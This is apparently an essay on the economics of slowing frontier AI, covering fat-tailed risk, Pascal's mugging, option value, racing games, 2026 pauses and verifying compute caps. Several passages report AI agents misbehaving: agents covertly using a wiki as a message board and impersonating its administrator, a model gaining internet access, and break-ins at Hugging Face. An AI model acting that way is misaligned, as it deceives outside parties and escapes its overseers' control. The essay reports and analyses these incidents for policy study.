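Weitzman showed that uncertainty about a probability distribution can make its tails fatter. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve, but people have to estimate its width from a limited number of past observations. The true curve may be wider than their estimate, and allowing for that turns the bell curve into a Student-t curve, which has fatter tails. More observations make the tails thinner, but they remain fatter than a bell curve's because extreme events are rare and so provide little data.

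A disaster could halve what people have to live on, a worse one could halve it again, and so on. If each further halving doubles the harm, and the probability of n halvings falls in proportion to 1/n³, then twenty halvings are an eighth as likely as ten but about 1,000 times as harmful. They therefore add nearly 130 times as much to the expected loss as ten do, and thirty halvings add nearly 40,000 times as much. As more halvings are included, the expected loss grows without limit, because the harm eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks.

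Weitzman's dismal theorem is a more general version of this. It shows that the amount people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the analysis allows for worse outcomes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no stable answer, because the result depends mostly on the worst outcome the analyst chooses to include.

Weitzman accepted that a real analysis needs a floor, and based it on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. He calculated that if they value its survival at 1,000 times their current consumption, removing a 0.5% chance of losing it is worth about 83% of their consumption. If the multiple is 100, which is roughly what studies find for a single person's life, the same formula gives a third. Nobody knows the right multiple to within a factor of ten.

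The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), objecting to Weitzman's assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose people could spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid that might hit the Earth. On Weitzman's assumption, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is one in a number written as 10 followed by a million zeros, but no society would pay this. Nordhaus concluded that losing everything is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, and that this is enough to prevent the infinite result.

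He also showed that a fat tail alone isn't enough to make the expected loss infinite. If each halving of consumption is a quarter as likely as the one before and doubles the harm, it adds half as much to the expected loss as the previous one, and the total stays finite. If each halving instead makes the harm eight times as great, the contributions double each time and the total is infinite. The theorem therefore holds only if the tail is very fat or the aversion to loss is very strong.

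Nordhaus then looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Their distribution had a fat tail, but the theorem would have applied only if people were more averse to risk than they usually seem to be. This is weak evidence about AI because every country in the data survived, and most collapses happened while the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

His most useful point for AI policy is that the theorem doesn't include policies. A possible catastrophe affects a decision only if the decision changes its probability or size. If no available measure could prevent the worst outcome, that outcome is no reason to prefer one measure to another, however terrible it is. Someone who cites extinction to justify a costly restriction therefore has to show that the restriction would make extinction less likely, not just that it would reduce lesser harms such as fraud.

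Part of Weitzman's argument still holds and is important. Nordhaus compares it to writing a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners might start with the kind of earthquake that comes once a century, keep buildings 100 metres from the fault, and then consider rarer earthquakes. The distance may barely change, or it may grow a good deal before it settles. It keeps growing without end only if something like the dismal theorem applies. AI probably resembles the second case, where the distance grows and then settles, because extinction is a finite loss but large enough to outweigh many likelier outcomes, so an analyst who counted only ordinary accidents would get the wrong answer.

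Weitzman and Nordhaus ended up closer than their first exchange suggests. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

### Is this a Pascal's wager?

Critics often dismiss concern about extreme AI scenarios as a Pascal's wager. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), the writer Cory Doctorow calls worrying about intelligent AI "at best a distraction". Techdirt filed Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) under the heading "Pascal's-AI-wager".

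The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as though God exists, because believers gain eternal happiness if he does and lose only a few earthly pleasures if he doesn't. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so even a doubter should choose belief.

The usual reply to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Belief and disbelief then both have a chance of an infinite reward, so the wager gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

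*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a version of Pascal's wager without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people so large that nobody could write it out in full. The threat is absurd, but the number takes only a few symbols to describe. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number big enough to outweigh it. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars," Yudkowsky wrote, but he could not satisfactorily explain what was wrong with the argument.

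In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), an unarmed mugger offers to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and he puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet.

Pascal reasons better earlier in the conversation. He gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning with ten times the money. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money instead, Pascal answers that this is much less likely, since he doubts the mugger has that much. His probability falls as the promise grows, and he loses only when he settles on one probability for any promise the mugger might make.

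A government that ignores every danger below a fixed probability can end up ignoring a large combined risk. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and the government faces 10,000 separate dangers, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a disaster. It would ignore all of them, although together they have about a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. Somebody could also avoid the cutoff by dividing one danger into many smaller ones.

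It is better to ask what evidence the probability is based on. The mugger's victim has no evidence except the mugger's word, and admits a tiny probability only because nothing is absolutely impossible. No ordinary observation would raise or lower it. A probability based on evidence can deserve attention even when it is very small. For example, astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and revise the estimate when they find a new asteroid.

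The probabilities that people give for AI catastrophes are far higher than the one in 10 quadrillion in Bostrom's story. In METR's pilot study, the sceptical group's median estimates for several extreme events were below 0.5%, and the worried group's were above 18%. Even 0.5% is 50 trillion times the probability in the story. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call anything below 5% "extremely unlikely", yet most risks people insure against, such as a car crash in a given year, are in that range. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to cases with high stakes, whatever the probability.

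People should also update these estimates as evidence comes in. Much of Moody's article describes what AI agents have done. In one case, OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board and posed as its administrator by replacing one letter of the administrator's username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. Such incidents are far from a catastrophe, but they should change people's estimates a little. If a speed-up at Anthropic faded within a year, that should change them in the other direction.

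A critic could reply that the relevant number is the chance that a particular policy prevents a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% and a testing body removes 0.1% of that risk, the chance that the body prevents one is one in 100,000. This is small, but governments ordinarily act on chances of this size. American regulators commonly act on chemicals that increase a person's lifetime chance of cancer by less than that.

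It is fairer to call an argument a Pascal's wager when the people making it treat the loss as practically unlimited, as some writers do by counting everyone who might ever live. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub claims that buying a £2 pint of beer would keep a vaccine factory open and prevent human extinction. The customer puts the chance of this at one in a quadrillion. Balfour uses an estimate of ten quadrillion future people, so the pint would save ten lives on average, and the customer buys it.

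The same number would justify nearly any AI policy. At $1 million a life, a $500 billion slowdown that removed 20% of the risk would break even at a probability of one in four billion. A $500 billion programme to speed up AI would break even at the same probability if somebody thought that faster progress would remove 20% of some other extinction risk. The test can't help a government choose between the two policies because both pass it.

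Extreme outcomes on both sides of a choice can cancel. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%, but would also raise the chance of another equally bad catastrophe by one percentage point, perhaps because a less careful country took the lead. The slowdown would then have no net benefit, but its drawbacks would remain. If it raised the other chance by only half a point, it would still help, but half as much. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that misplaced fear of AI could hold back the breakthroughs that would make it safe.

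Such dangers don't necessarily cancel. When Balfour's customer argues that they do, the stranger replies that being able to tell a frightening story about every choice doesn't make the stories equally likely. The customer is then left with the absurd worry that his choice of grocery shop might destroy humanity. He has no evidence either way and would do better to ignore both stories. Governments, however, can gather evidence about AI by studying how rivals respond to a slowdown and whether companies obey one. They can then compare the dangers for which they have at least some evidence.

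### What waiting is worth, and how long measures take to build

Even a government that accepts all this might prefer to wait, because it will know more next year. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in 1974, using the example of whether to develop a natural area. People can develop preserved land later, but they can't restore the wilderness once they have developed it. When they expect to learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, now known as option value, that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

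In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein applied the idea to regulation. He argued that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

Keeping the option to slow down later can be worth more than slowing down now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case a slowdown would save $2 trillion. Slowing down now costs $500 billion and saves $200 billion on average, for a net loss of $300 billion. Never slowing down gains nothing. But if the government could first find out whether the danger was real and still slow down in time, it would have a 10% chance of spending $500 billion to save $2 trillion, for an average net gain of $150 billion.

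A testing body that costs $84 million a year looks extremely cheap by comparison. Five years of funding would cost $420 million, which would be worth paying even if the body created only a 0.3% chance of discovering the danger in time. Most of its value may therefore come from showing when to take bigger steps, which the original break-even calculation left out. But the government would also need the legal power to slow companies down and a way to check that they had done so.

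False alarms reduce the value of the option. If the tests indicate a danger that isn't real, the government wastes $500 billion. In this example, if the tests gave a false alarm in a third of cases where there was no danger, the cost would cancel the entire $150 billion. Better tests are valuable to both sides, since they prevent needless restrictions as well as disasters.

Acting and not acting can both have irreversible effects. Weitzman noted that emitting greenhouse gases and investing massively in clean energy might each turn out to be a hugely expensive mistake that people can't undo. The asymmetry is greater for AI, because a government can end a slowdown but can't reverse an extinction. However, deaths caused by a slowdown that delays a medicine are also irreversible, and a government may find it hard to close an agency once it exists. Option value is a reason to make whichever choice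 leaves more possibilities open, which may not be the more cautious one.

Waiting keeps the option open only if the warning comes early enough to act on. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be any length up to 24 months. A government that needs 18 months to prepare a slowdown will be ready in time in only 25% of cases. If it does most of the work in advance and needs only three more months, it will be ready in 87.5%. If the option is worth $150 billion, that preparation is worth about $94 billion.

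Real warnings have been shorter than the time it takes to make rules. Staff at OpenAI noticed the agents' message board about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, while New York's RAISE Act takes effect nine months after the governor signed its final amendments. A government that waited for a company to announce that it had crossed a threshold, as Anthropic did, would also lose the months the company took to decide. Faster progress would shorten the warnings further.

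Some measures need little preparation. A company can stop a training run almost at once, so a government with the necessary legal power could wait until late to order a stop. Recruiting inspectors who understand frontier models takes much longer. Building reliable ways to check how another country uses its chips, and persuading that country to accept them, could take years. Governments that want to keep the option of a slowdown should therefore begin with inspectors and verification, even if they hope never to use them.

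## Could acting early make things worse?

Acting early can increase the danger it is meant to reduce. The most common objection is that rivals will not slow down, so a country that does might lose the lead to a less careful one. An agency with power over AI might also misuse that power, and a slowdown could delay medicines and other benefits. Doing nothing has side effects too. For example, a frightened legislature might pass bad laws after a disaster.

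### Two players and one button

At an October meeting run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, people disagreed about whether companies that might start recursive self-improvement are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer (2026) modelled the question as a simple game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*.

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start. A player that starts gains 1, and the other gains nothing from it. Each start also causes an expected harm, r, to both players. If both start, the harms add up to 2r each. Your own payoffs are then:

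| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **You start** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| **You hold back** | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a player's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so a selfish player starts whenever r is below 1. Conitzer tries three values of r. If r is 1/4, both players start and each gains 1/2. If r is 3/4, both still start, but each loses 1/2, when both would have had 0 if neither had started. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises only when r is between 1/2 and 1. If r is 3/2, starting lowers a player's own payoff, so a selfish player holds back even if the rival starts.

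Conitzer writes that most people at the meeting would have put r well above 3/2. In this version of the game, they have no reason to race.

The result changes if a second project adds no danger. Suppose self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. If both players start, each then gets 1 − r. With r at 3/2, starting loses you 1/2 whatever your rival does. Holding back loses you 3/2 if your rival starts, but nothing if your rival also holds back, so you do best by matching your rival's choice. This game, known as a Stag Hunt, has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither player can improve on by changing course alone: both start, or both hold back.

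Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If it is and one neighbour lights candles, the whole house burns, so the other might as well light candles too. It would be crazy for both to end up doing this, but they could drift into it if they had always lit tiny candles and the shops suddenly sold only huge ones. Conitzer thinks AI companies may be drifting in the same way, because each is used to the others pushing ahead.

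Governments would need different remedies for the two games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, trust isn't enough, because a player gains by starting even if it is sure its rival won't. Starting has to carry a penalty, although the penalty can be small. With r at 3/4, any penalty above 1/4 makes holding back the better choice. In the Stag Hunt, players need only enough confidence in each other, and they need less of it the more dangerous both believe self-improvement to be. With r at 3/2, holding back is the better choice for a player who thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. With r at 10, any likelihood above 10% is enough.

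The game leaves out the fear that a rival who gets there first will dominate you. If being the only one to hold back lowers a player's payoff by a further 1, the confidence you need in the Stag Hunt that your rival will also hold back rises from 67% to 80%. In the version where harms add up, a player with r at 3/2 whose rival has started then does better to start too, losing 2 rather than the 2.5 lost by holding back. Fear of being dominated can therefore create a race that the danger alone would have prevented.

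Conitzer also gives both players the same r, whereas real companies disagree about the risk. A company that puts r at 1/4 will start whatever its rival does. If a second company starting doesn't add to the harm, a more worried rival then does best to start as well, so one optimistic company can set off the race. There is also no real button to press, since self-improvement comes in degrees. Conitzer notes that people could create a sharp decision by defining a clear red line, which would also make it easier for each side to tell whether the other had crossed it.

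### Would a slowdown hand the lead to someone worse?

The usual argument for staying in the race is that somebody less careful would otherwise win it. Roger Dearnaley illustrates this with rough numbers in a comment under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Suppose a company thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. By its own estimate, dropping out would double the chance of disaster from 20% to 40%. Amodei's company has similarly said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

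The reasoning is valid, but every company can apply it to itself. If the staff at each of three companies believe that theirs is the only careful one, at least two of the three groups are wrong, and all three companies will race.

The usual international worry is that China would catch up if American companies slowed down, which is one reason Amodei opposes a stop. He estimates that their lead over Chinese companies is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even a moderate slowdown could erase it.

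Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the more important lead is in computing power, where the United States has about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American company could slow down to China's pace and have compute left over for safety and security. Suppose China has one unit of AI compute and uses half of it for research. If the United States also used half a unit for research, it would have 8.5 units left to run models for businesses and the military, 17 times China's 0.5.

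This is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown means losing, but it depends on the chip advantage lasting. Export controls could fail, or China could pool its chips in one project while American companies kept competing with one another. Parrack also assumes that pacing has safety benefits and asks only whether the country can do it without falling behind.

A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal it. Parrack points out that China could close much of the gap overnight by copying the finished models or the research behind them, and that the companies are not on track to keep out a determined state. Time spent on security could therefore protect the lead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This effect would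 be smaller the more progress Chinese companies can make on their own.

Mowshowitz thinks the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts it is big enough for what safety requires. He expects making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so China would probably have to take part. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

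Both could be right, since Mowshowitz is talking about precautions and Lifland about a much longer delay. A lead of several months could allow time for better security and a good deal of testing, but not for a decade of research. Talks with China have at least begun on a small scale. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

### What the 2026 pauses bought

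Companies have slowed AI development several times, which provides some evidence about the drawbacks and benefits of doing so. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

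OpenAI didn't plan these pauses to pace the industry. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed the company by weeks to months, and notes that it has had to notify more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might plausibly have been no slower overall, but nobody knows whether the same accidents would have happened at a lower speed.

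Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). StanislavKrym quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates, using the AI Futures Project's model, that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

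More than nine-tenths of the delay disappears because research continues while the training run waits. Staff and agents can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, using some of the chips that the run would have occupied. When the run starts, it benefits from everything they learned. If training methods become five times as efficient each year, as Kwa estimated, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 20% more out of the same chips. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) calls this stock of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". It is a reason to delay using new models instead of delaying their training.

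The same logic applies to what Anthropic gave up by delaying. If dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, the company has probably fallen only slightly behind in research, though it may lose sales while its newest product is late. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Outsiders can't tell, so a rival has little reason to respond with a pause of its own. The six-week delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to improve its security, but the benefit would come from that work rather than from the later date.

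The AI Futures Project and people using its model have also estimated the effect of stronger measures.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before each new model does AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
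| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The figures for superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). A waiting period can delay superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each new model, and every delay slows work on the next. But researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei's waiting period would gain far less than the extra year or two he hoped for.

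The cap has a larger effect because it limits the experiments themselves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research would have to cut that share by about three-quarters to meet a 15% cap. They think even a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to negotiate something more lasting. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) suggests combining the two measures, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

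These estimates all depend on one group's view of how an intelligence explosion would unfold, so they don't confirm one another. The ranking is more believable than the number of days, because it follows from what each measure still allows companies to do.

A company that stops alone can also delay progress only by as much as its lead. If it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, the world gains at most three months, because the rival then overtakes it. The United States faces the same limit with China, although it may gain more time if Chinese companies depend on American models. A joint slowdown does not have this limit. Pauses by single companies are therefore useful mainly for fixing known problems and for practising. A long delay requires other companies, and eventually other countries, to slow down too.

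### Harder to count than missile silos

A joint slowdown lasts only if each side can check on the other. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos, which stay in one place and have one purpose. Large data centres are also visible from above and use a great deal of electricity, but satellites can't show whether a company is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. A company can also split a training run between several sites, and the finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

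A single run can use a small part of a large company's computing power. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, roughly what a good AI chip from a few years ago manages in practice, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips for 90 days. That is about 3% of the chips at a company with a million of them. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the models it released in 2026.

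Dean and Larsen (2026) give the most detailed proposal for checking companies, in the full version of their plan for moving compute. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on which model and data, and for how many chip-hours. It would classify each job as capabilities research or something else and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

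If that means 6% of a company's total compute, it is enough to hide the training run described above. Hiding a whole research programme would be harder, because it needs thousands of experiments before the final run. A company with a 15% cap could use at most 21%, which is well over its allowance but far below the 64% in the example. The audit would therefore be better at slowing research in general than at preventing anyone from training a particular model.

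Waiting periods need a different check. Annawang suggests that a company file a "hash" of each new model with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights that reveals nothing useful about them. The company could use the model only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The hash would prove that the model hadn't changed since the hash was filed, but it wouldn't expose a second, undeclared model, so inspectors would still need access to the logs.

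Checking a foreign country is harder, because American law can give an auditor the right to enter a data centre in Texas but not one in China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research while keeping today's safe applications available. They treat verification as a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

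The technology for verifying a treaty isn't ready. IFP wants the government and industry to form a consortium that would develop prototypes, set up hardware for testing them, and coordinate building one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants prizes for inventors, research programmes at two federal science agencies, and better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor another country's compute without its help. Few of these steps would be necessary if inspectors could already rely on the tools. For now, governments could audit companies at home much more easily than verify a treaty.

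Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can limit a dangerous technology without trusting each other. The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on missile launchers relied on satellites to check compliance, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. Negotiators tended to limit what they could check. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it.

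Voluntary restraint has a mixed record. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963, so a pause that breaks down can still help lead to an agreement.

The comparison is weakest on how much cheating the parties can tolerate. If each side has 1,000 missiles, a hidden extra 20 changes little. If AI can speed up AI research, a few months of hidden research might give one side a large and growing lead, so inspectors would have to catch violations sooner and miss fewer of them. A fast intelligence explosion would make an agreement more valuable but harder to verify. If progress is slower, imperfect checks may be good enough, because each side would have time to notice a violation and respond.

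### What people lose by waiting

Even a slowdown that everyone obeyed would delay the benefits of AI. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that AI could greatly speed up medicine and economic growth, and that these benefits to people alive now are easier to predict than effects on the distant future. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because faster medical progress might save nearly a billion people who would otherwise die in that decade.

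His figure looks too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or a little over 600 million in a decade, and AI couldn't prevent all of those deaths from the first day. But his conclusion about the ten-year delay still holds if only people alive today count. Reducing the risk of losing eight billion people by one percentage point saves 80 million on average, so the delay would do more harm than good if AI could have saved even a seventh of those who died. The one-year delay would save far more people than died because of it, even if AI could have prevented every death that year, since a ten-point reduction saves 800 million on average.

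Barnett's more important claim is that no realistic delay would make AI much safer. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction. He argues that planes, elevators and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and that stopping AI development would interrupt this process. Writing in January 2026, he also saw no evidence that AI models were only pretending to behave well.

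Learning from use is a strong argument against long pauses that keep models away from everyone, but it is weaker for models that companies use only internally, because the public sees little of their faults. Learning this way also requires that people survive the failures and have time to fix them before the next model arrives. A commenter on Barnett's essay observed that people find it harder to adapt to a technology that changes very fast. The July break-ins don't prove that models are deceptive, but they happened when large numbers of agents were working with little supervision, which is very different from the ordinary conversations that reassured Barnett.

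AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several arguments against slowing down that are about timing, including that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive. If so, pausing too early wastes time that people will need later. This supports saving a slowdown for later, but only if somebody can recognise the right moment.

How much the public loses also depends on what slows down. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of compute used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, so people would have more access to existing models while new ones came more slowly. IFP's version of pacing would have a similar effect, and could also produce more tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

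Barnett doubts that specialised tools can replace general-purpose agents. In reply to a comment, he argued that medical progress depends on whole industries. More money for medical research in 1925, he said, would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because nobody could yet make enough liquid helium. General agents could help build those industries, but he thinks the abilities that make them useful for this also make them dangerous.

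He is probably right that nobody can separate all the benefits from the danger. But his example also suggests that much of the delay in medicine comes from factories, clinics and supply chains, which existing models can already help improve. A slowdown of a few months in frontier research would therefore harm patients much less than a few months without any AI.

### More power for governments and large companies

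Barnett also objects that society-wide caution requires coercion. An agency that can block an AI model can use that power to punish a company whose owners have offended the president, or to reserve the best models for the military. Amodei, who supports such a power, wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland also supports it but expects many disputes, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature to settle them. He still prefers it to letting companies weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

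A temporary power can also become permanent. Scientists who stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 agreed on safety rules the following year and resumed the work, but many countries' bans on human cloning have no end date. A law on pacing could expire unless legislators renewed it, and could require the agency to publish its reasons. Courts could then overturn decisions based more on politics than on risk.

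The charge of regulatory capture also applies to measures that look neutral. If each company could use at most 15% of its compute for research, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 for research, and a challenger with 100,000 could use 15,000. Without the cap, the challenger might put 90,000 into research to catch up, while the larger company used perhaps 650,000. The cap would therefore increase the larger company's advantage in research compute from about 7:1 to 10:1. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting companies well behind the frontier, but they would have to keep revising the exemption as those companies caught up.

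Audits create another kind of power, because logs showing who ran which experiment on what data would be extremely valuable to a rival or a spy. The auditor would therefore need security at least as good as the companies'. But without penalties, the companies keep most of the power. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the bank supervisors Amodei takes as a model are effective because the government can punish a bank.

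### Rules written in a hurry

Governments can't avoid all these side effects by waiting, because a serious incident could push them into the hasty rules that IFP fears. The very broadly worded Sanders and Casar bill is an early example. Its sponsors introduced it about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and an attack with victims would put Congress under much more pressure.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try pacing eventually, either because progress becomes frighteningly fast or because incidents continue. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position, and prefers a policy that can adjust the speed in either direction. Nobody has settled how such a policy would work, and he argues that unless someone does so now, policymakers will turn to a flawed version later.

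A crude ban after a disaster could last for years and stop useful work along with dangerous work, which would harm patients far more than a 60-day wait between models. This should concern people who want fast progress as much as those who fear it. IFP suggests that reducing the risks may be necessary for rapid progress to continue.

A government that has a plan for slowing AI down, and an agency ready to carry it out, may do so when there is no need. A sceptic could reasonably ask that the law authorising a slowdown also require strong evidence before one begins and set an early date for it to end. Legislators are more likely to agree to such limits before a crisis than during one.
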